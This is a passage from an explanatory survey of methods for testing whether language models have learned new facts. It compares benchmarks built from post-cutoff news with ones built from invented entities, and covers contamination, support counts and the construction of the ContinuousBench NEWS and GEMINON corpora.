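# Testing whether language models have learned new facts: recent news, invented entities and the flaws of each

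## What a test of newly learned facts must establish

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. During training, the model predicts each next token in text from the web, books and other sources, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering the facts one by one. For example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because training on many documents made that continuation more likely.

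Researchers often want to know whether a particular body of text has taught a model anything. They may be updating a model with this year's events, comparing two training methods, or working with records that nobody can share, such as clinical notes. One proposal for such records is to train a text generator on them under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can influence the result, and then release the generator's output instead of the originals. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether this output still teaches a model what the originals would have taught it.

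The obvious way to test whether a model has learned facts from a text is to train it on the text and then ask it questions. A correct answer proves little if the model could have given it beforehand, so the evaluator needs facts that the model did not know and could not guess. Such facts are hard to find for a model that has already trained on much of the public web.

### How a model takes in facts

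Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how small models learned facts from artificial biographies. Each invented person had a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models first learned the overall distribution of attribute values, so they could give a plausible university for a person without knowing the right one. Their performance then reached a plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They began to link values to names only after this plateau.

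The level of the plateau has an exact definition. Training penalises a prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true value. If value *a* occurs with probability p(a), the best model that knows the distribution and nothing else has an average loss of

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

which is the entropy of the distribution. Zucchet and colleagues call this the "no knowledge" baseline. A model that does better must have learned something about individual people.

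They also separate knowledge from memorisation of a sentence by testing each person's attributes in sentence patterns that did not appear in the model's training data for that person. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a training passage exactly, and factual memorisation, where it can answer a question about a fact that appeared only in a training document.

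In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented statements, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They graded the answers both strictly (the answer had to be exactly what the question asked for) and leniently (the fact only had to appear). When training repeated the statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. The model could recite the fact but often could not correctly answer what would happen to a Zorvathine vessel full of liquid nitrogen. Training on 24 varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. A model has acquired knowledge, then, when it can answer questions from its own weights about facts in its training text, and a good test words its questions differently from that text.

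Training on a fact does not guarantee that a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learn and forget facts throughout training, and that a fact's frequency does not fully explain this. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models that continued training on new documents and found that they learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities. So even an evaluator who has a list of a model's training documents must test the model to find out what it knows.

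### Cutoffs, and the difference between recalling and reading

A model's cutoff is the date its training data ends, according to its developer. A post-cutoff fact is a real fact that first became true or public after that date. A developer may give two different dates for the same model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, but the comparison table in its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists February 2025. The table gives what Anthropic calls the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

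Researchers can also estimate an effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's behaviour shows that it knows a given source or topic. This date may differ from the official cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to give test designers a guarantee.

A second distinction is whether the answer comes from the model's weights or from the prompt. A closed-book question comes without a document, so the model has to answer from its weights. An open-book question comes with a document that may contain the answer. O'Neill and colleagues asked their original model the same questions both ways. Under lenient grading, it scored 4% without the fact and 91% with the fact in the prompt. The weights were identical in both runs, so the second score measures the model's ability to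 read the answer from the prompt.

Some reading tests are relevant to closed-book testing because they also need facts that a model has not met. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) searches Wikidata, a public database of factual claims, for entries that changed after a model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's club when he moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It then gives the model a Wikipedia article that contains the new answer. Its scores therefore don't measure whether the model has learned the fact, but an evaluator could ask the same questions without the article.

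### Three forms of contamination

Contamination means that a test's questions, answers or underlying facts appeared in a model's earlier training data. People use the word for different problems, which have different remedies.

In the simplest case, the model has already seen the question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, copied word for word. The developers have since fixed the error. It also matters whether the model saw the answers, and *DCR* (2025) treats questions with and without answers as separate levels of contamination. Developers try to filter out copies, usually by searching for matching strings of text, but reworded versions get through. Spiesberger and colleagues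 ran several published filters on the reworded duplicates they had found for two programming benchmarks. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the duplicate pairs for one benchmark and 0.57% for the other. These benchmarks test coding rather than recall, so the figures may not apply to tests of facts, though facts can be reworded as easily as programming exercises.

A model can also have seen the fact without having seen the question. If an evaluator writes a question today about a treaty signed in 1990, the model may already have learned the answer in training. Wu and colleagues criticize benchmarks that gather newly published exam questions and coding problems because nobody has checked whether the knowledge they test is also new. In tests of recall, this problem is more serious than exposure to the question itself, because a model can learn the answer from any encyclopedia article on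 the treaty, and a search for copies of the question won't detect that.

A model can also infer some answers from things it has seen. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking which company hosted a party on September 15, 2025 to celebrate that year's Emmy Awards. A model with no data from that month may well answer, correctly, that it was Netflix. Scheduled events cause a similar problem. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates where a model's knowledge ends, excludes questions about them, along with questions that general knowledge could answer. This is contamination in a slightly loose sense, because nothing from the test has leaked, but the effect on the score is the same, and no filter on the training data could prevent it.

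### What the test has to meet

The fact must therefore meet three requirements. It must not already be in the model, the model must be unable to guess it, and the model must be able to learn it from the corpus, the collection of documents meant to teach it.

Evaluators normally take a wrong answer to a closed-book question as a sign that the model does not know the fact, but the model may still retain some trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model one at a time, then picked out cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the cases trained on repeated statements, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log probability remained, so the weights still held some information about the fact that the questions did not detect. A fact that looks new might likewise be one the model has partly forgotten, which further training could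 revive more easily than it could teach a truly new one.

A model can answer a question correctly by guessing, without knowing the fact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use four-option questions for part of their evaluation, and a model that knows nothing would get a quarter of these right on average. Guessing works less often on open questions with many possible answers, but it can still succeed. One model in *LLMLagBench* earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, through guessing or errors in grading. Models also differ in how often they guess, so two models that know equally little can get different scores. In the same test, refusal rates on questions about events after a model's knowledge ended ranged from 13% to 99%.

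A test must ask about facts that a model could learn from the corpus. If an answer appeared only once, in passing, in one document out of 200,000, a model's failure to learn it is weak evidence against the training method, since perhaps no method would have succeeded. Evaluators can guard against this by recording each question's support count, which is the number of separate documents in the corpus that contain its answer. Liu and colleagues base their main results on questions with support counts of roughly 200 or more. They chose these questions because differential privacy is meant to suppress what only one record contains, so a fair test of it has to ask about things that many records share.

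### Access dependency, and how to express a gain

Liu and colleagues check most of this by testing the model on the questions before it trains on the corpus and again after it trains on the original documents. If the first score is near chance and the second is much higher, the questions have what they call access dependency, meaning that a model can answer them only if it has had access to the corpus. The low first score indicates that the model neither knew the facts already nor could guess the answers, and the high second score shows that the facts can be learned. Both scores are needed, because unanswerable questions or wrong answer keys would also produce a low first score, and any easy test would produce a high second score.

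ContinuousBench also requires the same starting model to be used both for writing the synthetic text and for training on it. In earlier studies, a stronger model often wrote the text, so the weaker model trained on it could have improved by picking up the stronger model's existing knowledge.

The two measurements give the quantities that evaluators report. The baseline is accuracy on the test before training on the corpus, and the gain is accuracy afterwards minus the baseline. Because a model that starts at 40% has less room to improve than one that starts at 10%, it can help to use the normalised gain,

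(after − before) / (1 − before),

with accuracies written as fractions. A rise from 0.10 to 0.55 and a rise from 0.40 to 0.70 both give 0.5. The formula has a neat reading when the baseline is pure luck. If a model guesses correctly at rate b, and after training knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at the old rate, its new accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)b. Solving for k gives (a − b)/(1 − b), so the normalised gain is the share of facts that the model has learned. Where the baseline reflects real knowledge or skill, that reading no longer holds.

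### Why ordinary tests fail

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem using IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model has to label as positive or negative. Researchers have used it widely to judge privacy-protected synthetic text. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, labels 94.2% of 5,000 test reviews correctly with prompting alone and 97.0% after training on 40,000 real reviews. This leaves a range of 2.8 points for comparing methods of making synthetic reviews.

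Training on two kinds of synthetic text gave scores in between. Reviews generated under differential privacy gave 95.9%, and reviews generated without privacy protection gave 96.4%. The difference is 22 reviews out of 5,000. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a standard error of about 0.4 points on that difference, nearly as large as the difference itself. On the benchmark's questions about invented creatures, the scores for the same two kinds of text differ by almost 89 points.

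Normalising does not fix the IMDB comparison. Dividing the 2.8-point gain from real reviews by the 5.8 points available above the baseline gives 48%, but it enlarges the noise along with the signal. The baseline also depends on the prompt. The 94.2% came from the best of several prompts, and the same model scored only 79.7% with one set of three worked examples in the prompt. An evaluator who happened to choose that prompt would have reported a gain of 17 points, most of it due to the poor prompt. More fundamentally, judging the tone of a review is a general skill that the model had before it saw the corpus, so adding test reviews would shrink the error bars without making the task a test of what the corpus contains.

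### Where evaluators turn instead

Evaluators who want facts that pass these checks mostly use either real events from after the cutoff or invented ones. ContinuousBench uses both, with one corpus of recent news and another about made-up creatures. An older option is to alter real facts, but *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) found that an altered fact conflicts with everything else the model has learned. After training on such edits to well-known facts, a Llama model answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. Zheng, Shao and colleagues, who wrote the paper, prefer invented events set in the 2030s, partly because real news soon enters the training data of newer models. The first problem with real events is that a fact published after the cutoff may not be new to the model. Many evaluators therefore screen the questions,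 removing those a model already answers closed-book, but the questions that remain may differ in kind from those removed. Invented facts are new by construction, but a model that trains on a lot of fiction may learn how the fiction tends to go and score well without learning the particular facts. A training method that works on imaginary creatures may also do worse on news. Once either kind of test is published, the next generation of models may train on it.

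## The case for real facts published after the cutoff

An organisation updating a model will train it on news, reports and encyclopedia articles, so people who favour real post-cutoff facts argue that a test should use the same kind of text. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) make this case for news in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. They contrast a simple statement, that John Smith works at ACME Corporation, with a December 2024 headline in which advocates of Ukraine's incursion into Russian territory predict that it will give Kyiv leverage in peace talks. The statement fits a database entry with a person, a relation and a company, but the headline is hard to break into such entries because it reports both a prediction and the people who hold it. News articles may also contradict one another, and they leave things out because journalists assume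 that readers have followed the story.

News coverage is uneven as well. Hundreds of outlets report a major cricket match, while a council decision may appear in one local paper. Liu and colleagues describe their news corpus as a stress test partly for this reason. An evaluator can use the natural variation in how many articles support each fact to see how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. In Liu and colleagues' corpus of invented creatures, by contrast, the designers decided how often each fact appears.

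Real facts also connect to what a model already knows. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection in WikiDYK, a test built on the "Did you know" section of Wikipedia's front page. One of its facts is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. (The song is from 2005, so the fact is not recent.) A question about this fact asks for the song after describing an American artist, born in 1977, who reshaped hip-hop and once wrote a chorus for a female perspective. The model must use its older knowledge to recognise West, then recall the title from the new sentence. To ask the same about an invented musician, a test designer would first have to write a biography and teach it to the model.

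The last argument is that new questions are quick and cheap to produce. *OKBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) generates about 2,000 questions at a time from the previous day's news. A run of 2,350 questions on 22 March 2025 cost about $4.21, with $2.48 spent on writing the questions and $1.73 on checking them. An evaluator can therefore test a newly released model on news from the day before.

### Turning a month of news into questions

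Liu and colleagues' NEWS track, the news half of ContinuousBench, shows how much processing raw news needs before it can serve as a test. The track starts with the September 2025 news archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of web pages. Liu and colleagues extracted the title, text, publication date and website of each of the archive's 2,876,319 English documents. Cleaning, which they describe as collapsing extra spaces and line breaks, left 1,768,567 articles.

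They then removed duplicates. News agencies sell the same report to many outlets, and a hundred copies of one report would make a fact look far better supported than it is. A first pass deletes articles with identical text. A second pass takes the sets of five-word sequences in two articles, A and B, and estimates their containment:

|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

The pipeline deletes the shorter of two articles if their containment, the number of sequences they share divided by the number in the smaller set, is 0.80 or more. Dividing by the smaller set makes it possible to catch an agency report that a newspaper has padded out. When a 1,000-word article includes the whole of a 400-word report, containment is 1, although only about 40% of all the sequences in the two articles appear in both. The figure of 1,768,567 probably already reflects the removal of duplicates, because the paper gives it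 again for the articles that enter the next stage, and collapsing spaces alone would hardly eliminate a million documents.

Next, the pipeline groups articles by event. A small model turns the title and first paragraph of each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Within each seven-day window, the pipeline links articles that are among each other's nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into tightly connected clusters. It discards clusters of fewer than 25 articles and merges clusters from different windows if they overlap heavily. The windows help separate similar events that happen at different times. For example, India and Pakistan played each other three times in cricket's 2025 Asia Cup, on 14, 21 and 28 September, and reports of the three matches share much of their vocabulary. This stage produced 13,870 clusters containing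 465,966 articles.

Liu and colleagues used the 500 largest clusters. For each one, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the first 512 characters of up to 50 articles and asked it for 12 to 25 short facts. Every fact had to appear in at least three of the articles, which guards against one outlet's mistake. It also needed an anchor, such as a full date or a person's name, so that it would make sense without the articles. Gemini extracted 5,947 facts from 431 clusters, and most of the other 69 clusters were spam.

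The same model then turned the facts into questions, up to 12 per cluster. Each answer had to be a name, a date, a number with its unit, a place or an outcome, because short answers are easy to grade. It also had to appear in the same wording in at least three articles. Gemini's instructions also required a full date in the question. Liu and colleagues had tried generating questions directly from the articles, but they inspected the results by hand and found the two-step method much better. It produced 4,468 questions from 430 clusters.

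One of these questions asks who was the match referee when India played Pakistan in the Asia Cup on September 14, 2025. The question includes the date because the teams met three times in the tournament. The answer is Andy Pycroft. Match referees are seldom in the news, but India's players did not shake hands with their opponents after winning this match in Dubai, and Pakistan's cricket board demanded Pycroft's removal for staying silent about it. The *Hindustan Times* and the Indian site Asianet Newsable both covered the dispute the next day in different words, so neither article counts as a copy of the other.

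Liu and colleagues then removed the questions that Gemini answered correctly closed-book. The question about the referee stayed in because Gemini wrongly guessed Javagal Srinath, another international match referee. A separate check removed the 3.0% of questions that nobody could interpret without seeing the source. The two checks left 2,604 questions.

### Counting the articles behind an answer

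The pipeline still has to count the articles that contain each answer. A search for "Andy Pycroft" would miss articles that use only his surname, and it would count articles that mention him without making his role clear. Liu and colleagues use an open-book check instead. For each question, they retrieve the 1,000 or so articles whose embeddings are most similar to it and give them one at a time, with the question, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model. An article counts as support if the model answers correctly. With one candidate article, the model replied that the referee was not mentioned. With 648 others it gave Pycroft's name, so the question has a support count of 648. Doing this for all 2,604 questions requires checking about 2.6 million pairs of question and article.

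Liu and colleagues call the count a conservative lower bound because it excludes any article outside the thousand candidates, but errors can also push it up. An article about a different match with the same referee might lead the model to the right name, and the pipeline would count it as support. The count can also include articles that aren't independent reporting, because the duplicate filter will miss an agency report that a newspaper has thoroughly rewritten. A count of 648 reliably shows that a model will meet the answer very often in the corpus, but the exact number is less certain.

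An evaluator can use these counts to sort the questions by coverage. Of the 1,415 questions in the test set, 560 have at least 200 supporting articles, 133 have at least 600, and 54 have at least 800.

The pipeline does remove much of the unevenness that makes news attractive. Only about a quarter of the articles belong to any cluster, and the questions come from the 500 largest of nearly 14,000 clusters, so the test covers big stories and leaves out thinly reported ones. The smallest version of the corpus, with about 200,000 articles, contains only articles that support at least one question, so a model trained on it meets little of the irrelevant material in an ordinary news archive. Two larger versions, with about 580,000 and 1.7 million articles, put that material back and keep the same questions and support counts. An evaluator can train on more than one version to find out whether the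 extra text makes the facts harder to learn.

### Other designs

Wu and colleagues built AntiLeakBench from changed Wikidata entries, so they did not have to find facts in prose. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, and they used those with start and end dates. They found changes by grouping entries that share a subject and a relation and sorting them by start date. They left out values that change and then change back, such as the club of a footballer who returns to a former team, because the model's old answer would be correct again. For supporting text, they searched the history of the relevant Wikipedia page for a version written after the change, and accepted it only if the article's summary contained both the subject and the new object. They built questions for two periods, January 2022 to January 2023 and May 2023 to August 2024, to suit models with different cutoffs.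 Human checkers found 96.7% of the answers to the simple questions correct. Using Wikidata makes the answers reliable but limits the questions to the kinds of facts it records, such as club memberships and public offices, and excludes events such as a quarrel over a handshake.

OKBench collects articles from the previous 24 hours through the feeds of 29 outlets, from Reuters to *PC Gamer*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions about notable facts in the articles and, in a second step, rejects unclear questions. Anyone can run the program, so many versions of the test may exist at once. Each version carries a signature that records the model, its settings, the time of generation and a random identifier, and Li and colleagues ask users to report it with their results. They designed OKBench mainly to test models that look documents up, for which one article per question is enough,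 and they do not count support. An evaluator who trained a model on a single day's articles might find that many of the facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn them.

*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces News-2025, whose main strength is its size. It contains 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, about 342 million tokens, and an English translation by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The tested model trains on all the documents and on practice questions about some of them. The 10,000 test questions, written by GPT-5, are about other documents, so the model has to answer from what it learned from the articles themselves. As in OKBench, there is no record of how many documents contain each answer.

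Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested models in depth on a small corpus of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, including the Myanmar earthquake, Hurricane Melissa and the July floods in central Texas. The corpus has about 200,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the size of News-2025. They asked GPT-5 for 100 questions on each article, each requiring several pieces of information, and checked by hand for repeats. They also wrote indirect questions that don't mention a particular disaster, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?" To answer these, a model has to combine facts from several articles, without a familiar phrase in the question to help it recall the right passage. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, worked on a similarly small scale,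 with 126 hand-reviewed facts from seven major events of 2024, including the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. They paid members of the public to suggest three indirect questions for each fact, then refined the best one.

WikiDYK uses facts chosen by Wikipedia's editors, who pick about ten a day from new or greatly expanded articles and review them for clarity and verifiability. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,290 of these facts, each a single sentence, from January 2022 to April 2025 and used a language model to write 77,180 questions about them. Some questions ask for the sentence's subject or another detail in it, and others reword it. Multi-hop questions, like the one about Kanye West, combine the new fact with older knowledge. Another set checks whether training has erased things the model should already have known. Zhang and colleagues train the model on the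 sentence alone, repeating it 1,000 times in their main experiments. The facts are real, but the model doesn't have to pick them out of real articles, and the researchers control how often each one appears.

| Test | Material and dates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS, from Liu and colleagues | English web news, September 2025 | 4,468 questions before checks, 2,604 after |
| AntiLeakBench, from Wu and colleagues | Wikidata changes and Wikipedia articles, January 2022 to January 2023 and May 2023 to August 2024 | Depends on how many records changed |
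| OKBench, from Li and colleagues | News from the previous 24 hours | About 2,000 questions per run |
| News-2025, from Xu and colleagues | Chinese news with English translation, June and July 2025 | 170,000 documents, 10,000 test questions |
| Natural disasters, from Shenfeld and colleagues | Wikipedia articles on events of 2025 | About 200,000 tokens, 100 questions requested per article |
| WikiDYK, from Zhang and colleagues | "Did you know" facts, January 2022 to April 2025 | 12,290 facts, 77,180 questions |
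| World news, from Abonizio and colleagues | News articles, 2023 and 2024 | 117 articles, 468 questions |
| Major events, from Jan and colleagues | Facts about seven events of 2024 | 126 facts, each with a direct and an indirect question |

### Flaws of the material and their remedies

Errors can enter as soon as a program extracts text from a web page, since it may pick up menus, advertisements or spam along with the article. The model that writes the questions can then misread the text. Requiring three articles to agree, as the NEWS track does, removes many of these errors. For their practice questions, Xu and colleagues require the model to supply the passage that justifies each answer, and they discard the question unless that passage matches the source exactly. Designers could apply the same rule to test questions. Human checks suggest that modern pipelines make few plain mistakes. When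 reviewers compared 100 of OKBench's answers with the source articles, all 100 were correct. Machine translation can also introduce errors, particularly in names, so it helps that News-2025 keeps the Chinese originals and reports results in both languages.

An evaluator can also look for faulty questions by giving a model the right article and seeing whether it answers correctly. When Shenfeld and colleagues did this for their disaster questions, their model scored 91% under strict grading, which required every detail, and 100% under lenient grading, which accepted an incomplete answer if nothing in it was wrong. Nearly all of the questions were therefore sound. News-2025 is harder to judge. The best search system that Xu and colleagues tried with their smaller model correctly answered 39.5% of the English questions. The search may have missed the right article, or the questions may have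 been unclear without it. Only testing the model with the correct article supplied could show which explanation is right.

Sources may also disagree. After an earthquake, reported deaths rise for days, and two outlets may publish different totals on the same afternoon. The NEWS track's rule that three articles must contain the same answer does not fully solve this, because all three may repeat an early figure that later reports correct. The open-book check can also help, because Liu and colleagues publish the answer that the model gave with each candidate article, including wrong answers. If many articles lead to the same rival answer, an evaluator can drop the question. Using Wikipedia instead of news reduces the problem, since its editors have often settled on one figure by the time a test designer collects the article. However, the text then loses some of the conflict that Abonizio and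 colleagues value in news.

Some answers go out of date within a year, so benchmarks usually put a date in the question. The NEWS track asks who chaired the Pakistan Cricket Board as of September 2025, and OKBench asks what share of GDP the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced for defence as of February 26, 2025. AntiLeakBench has start and end dates for its facts but leaves them out of its questions, such as which sports team Lionel Messi is a member of. This works when the prompt contains a Wikipedia article from the right period, but a closed-book version would need a date. AntiLeakBench includes the outdated answer among its multiple-choice options, so an evaluator can tell old knowledge from a random error. As the questions moved to later periods, the rate at which one Mistral model chose the outdated answer rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, even though the prompt contained the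 new one.

Questions without a clear date or subject are the most common defect in the automated sets. A model writes each question with the article available, so it can easily leave out details that a reader without the article needs. Zhang and colleagues cite a question from earlier synthetic tests that asked only for "the value of y". OKBench's second step therefore rejects any question that refers to "the article", lacks an accurate date or fails to identify the people and organisations involved. Human reviewers read 200 of the questions that had passed and judged only 92% to be clear. One of the unclear questions was on what date Pope Francis was admitted to hospital "as of March 22, 2025". He had been in hospital in earlier years too, and the date does not show which stay the question means. A better question in the same project was which hospital admitted him on February 14, 2025,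 because that date identifies the stay. Automated checks that only look for a date will miss this difference.

Indirect questions can have a similar gap even when the date is clear. Many countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025 for reasons other than the disasters in Shenfeld and colleagues' corpus, such as war. A model that named one of them would be right, but its answer might not match a key based only on the articles. The designer can limit the question to natural disasters that the corpus covers or tell the grader to accept other correct countries. Limiting the question is safer for a test of learning, because a model could name a country with a long-running war from its older knowledge.

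## The case for invented facts

An evaluator who makes up a creature today can be sure that no existing model was trained on text about it, whatever its cutoff. This is the main argument for invented facts. Questions about the news of September 2025 may be new to Claude Haiku 4.5 but not to the later Claude Fable 5.1. Questions about an unpublished invention are new to both, so an evaluator can compare the two models on the same test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether their documents about fictional events were new to models by giving the models the beginning of a document and checking whether the continuation matched its last 50 tokens. Before training, the continuation almost never matched. With repeated training, matches became common, but only for documents in the training set.

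Invention also lets the evaluator decide how often a fact appears. A major cricket match gets more coverage than a council decision, but it also involves people already covered in the model's training data, so a better score on the match may not come from repetition alone. The evaluator can instead invent two similar people and mention one ten times and the other a thousand times. Zucchet and colleagues made some people in their artificial biographies appear more often than others. This shortened the plateau before the model began to link values to names, but the model then learned the rarely mentioned people more slowly. The best mix was more uneven when there were more people or less training. With news, an evaluator could remove some reports of a big story but could not add independent reports of a small one.

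Invented facts also need no annotation, because the designer writes them before the documents and so already has the answer key. For the NEWS track, Liu and colleagues had to extract the answers from articles and check them, since an article can be misread.

### From filled templates to imitation web pages

The simplest invented corpora are tables of facts turned into sentences. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced a set of artificial biographies of this kind in 2023, and Zucchet and colleagues adapted it for their experiments. One of the invented people is James Frida Zhu, born in Shanghai in 2042, who studied statistics at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, works for Global Dynamics and lives in Cairo. A program draws these values, picks a sentence pattern for each one, fills in the patterns and shuffles the sentences. No attribute follows from another, so a model can name Zhu's employer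 only by learning it from a sentence that states it or by a lucky guess. The drawback is that people don't write this way. Every sentence contains one fact and gives its subject's full name, so the model never has to work out who "she" is or find the fact in a paragraph about something else.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) keeps the templates but connects the people to one another. Its program builds family trees by repeatedly choosing a person and adding a parent or a child. It makes any two people friends with a fixed probability, assigns dates of birth that fit the family tree, and draws a job from over 300 options and a hobby from over 600. Each person then gets an article of about 160 tokens. The articles mention siblings and sons but not nephews, so to name David's nephew a model has to find David's sibling and then the sibling's son. Grammatical rules combine such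 relations into longer questions, such as one about the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The same rules write a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language, which returns every correct answer. PhantomWiki is an open-book test, but an evaluator could instead train a model on the articles and ask the questions without them.

Gong and colleagues also tried having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write the articles, but they found factual errors and went back to templates. Anyone who invents facts for a test faces this choice, because a language model writes more natural text than a template but may get the facts wrong.

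Invented entities can also be based on real ones. ALCUNA, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues published in 2023, creates artificial organisms by altering the properties and relations of real ones. Presenting the results as new organisms avoids most of the contradictions caused by altering facts about real entities. (Gong and colleagues point out that if Mozart's birth were moved to 2025, Beethoven's article could no longer mention that the two may have met in 1787.) However, each new organism keeps some properties of its real relatives, and a model that knows the relatives may guess those properties.

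TOFU, published by Pratyush Maini and colleagues in 2024, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. It is meant to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers first teach a model about the invented authors, then try to make it forget some of them. TOFU is less suited to testing learning. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that the release contains no documents, so an evaluator who wants a model to learn from prose has to write it. Liu and colleagues add that TOFU doesn't repeat facts enough to separate widely supported ones from those that appear once.

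The facts in these collections are mostly simple attributes. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wanted facts with consequences, so they wrote 75 short news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. In another, a new version of NumPy, a popular programming library, accepts "dim" as another name for the "axis" setting, and the model must work out what a line of code using "dim" will print. A model that can only recite the item will fail both questions. The researchers wrote nearly everything by hand because OpenAI's models tended to produce news too vague for clear questions, and questions that gave away their own answers. This limited the set to five questions per item, or 375 in all.

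Kirchenbauer and colleagues automated the process for FictionalQA and produced far more text. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, beginning with 100 seeds, one-paragraph premises for events that could have happened but did not. In each prompt, they gave the model a year and a few random words to make the premises differ, and told it to avoid time travel, space travel and other standard science fiction material. GPT-4o expanded each seed into a fact sheet of people and organisations, events, places, times and reasons. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in total.

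To find out which questions needed the documents, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each one with and without its document. They dropped the questions it answered correctly without the document, as well as questions with identical wording, which left 3,036. Some of these still overlap. For example, a corporate manual and an encyclopedia entry about the same seed led to a question on the first trial of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" and another on the first sound-absorbing moat, and the answer to both is Lake Ypsilon.

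FictionalQA's documents look much more like web pages than the biographies do, but its designers could not fully control what the model wrote in them. They suspect that the stories of different events are more alike than they intended, partly because accuracy also rose on questions about events they had left out of training.

### How GEMINON is built

GEMINON, the fictional half of ContinuousBench, uses a program to draw the facts and a language model to write the documents. Its creatures imitate Pokémon, the monsters in a Japanese game series, which have types such as fire or ice and can evolve into stronger forms. Liu and colleagues generated 600 creatures in 300 evolution lines, of which 100 have three stages, 100 have two and 100 have one.

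The program draws each line's primary type with equal probability from the 18 types in the real games and applies it to every stage. A creature can also have a second type. In a three-stage line, the probability of gaining one is 0.2 at the first stage, 0.4 at the second and 0.8 at the third. Once a line has a second type, the next stage keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise swaps it for a different one.

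Every creature also has six battle statistics, including attack, defence and speed, and a base stat total, which is their sum. For first-stage creatures, the program draws each statistic from a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers,

P(x) ∝ exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that statistic among first-stage creatures in a reference set of 998 real Pokémon. Heights and weights follow an exponential distribution instead, so small values are the most common. For later stages, the program multiplies the first-stage value by a ratio close to the average ratio among real Pokémon. It calculates the third stage from the first rather than from the second, so that the random variation does not build up.

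The program then draws an ability and a signature move from those in the games, choosing a move that matches one of the creature's types. Finally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a name and a classification, a short label such as "Frost Geminon". All 600 names must be different, so if the model repeats one, the program prompts it again with a list of names it may not use.

Before producing any documents, Liu and colleagues set aside 20 lines of each length, with 120 creatures in total, to appear in only one article each. The other 240 lines, with 480 creatures, appear many times. (The paper gives 180 lines, but setting aside 60 of the 300 leaves 240, which matches its count of 480 creatures.) They kept each line in one group. Otherwise, the corpus might describe a creature's first form 200 times and its second form once, and a model could infer the second form's primary type from the first.

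Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the articles in four formats. Wiki entries describe a creature in the style of an encyclopedia, and field journals record a trainer's informal observations. Evolution logs follow an evolutionary line through its stages, and comparisons describe two creatures side by side. The model wrote about 1,000 wiki entries and 1,000 journal notes for each frequently described creature, about 1,000 logs for each line with more than one stage, and three comparisons for each of the 114,960 possible pairs. This produced 1,408,369 usable articles.

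With each article, the model also returned a list of the attributes it had mentioned. A program converts about 70 variants and misspellings in these lists to standard names and discards entries that it can't identify. The lists provide the support counts, so GEMINON doesn't need the millions of open-book checks that the NEWS track required.

The smallest version of the corpus is a sample of 200,000 articles that covers the facts fairly evenly. At each step, the sampling program gives every remaining article the score

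Σ 1 / (1 + c),

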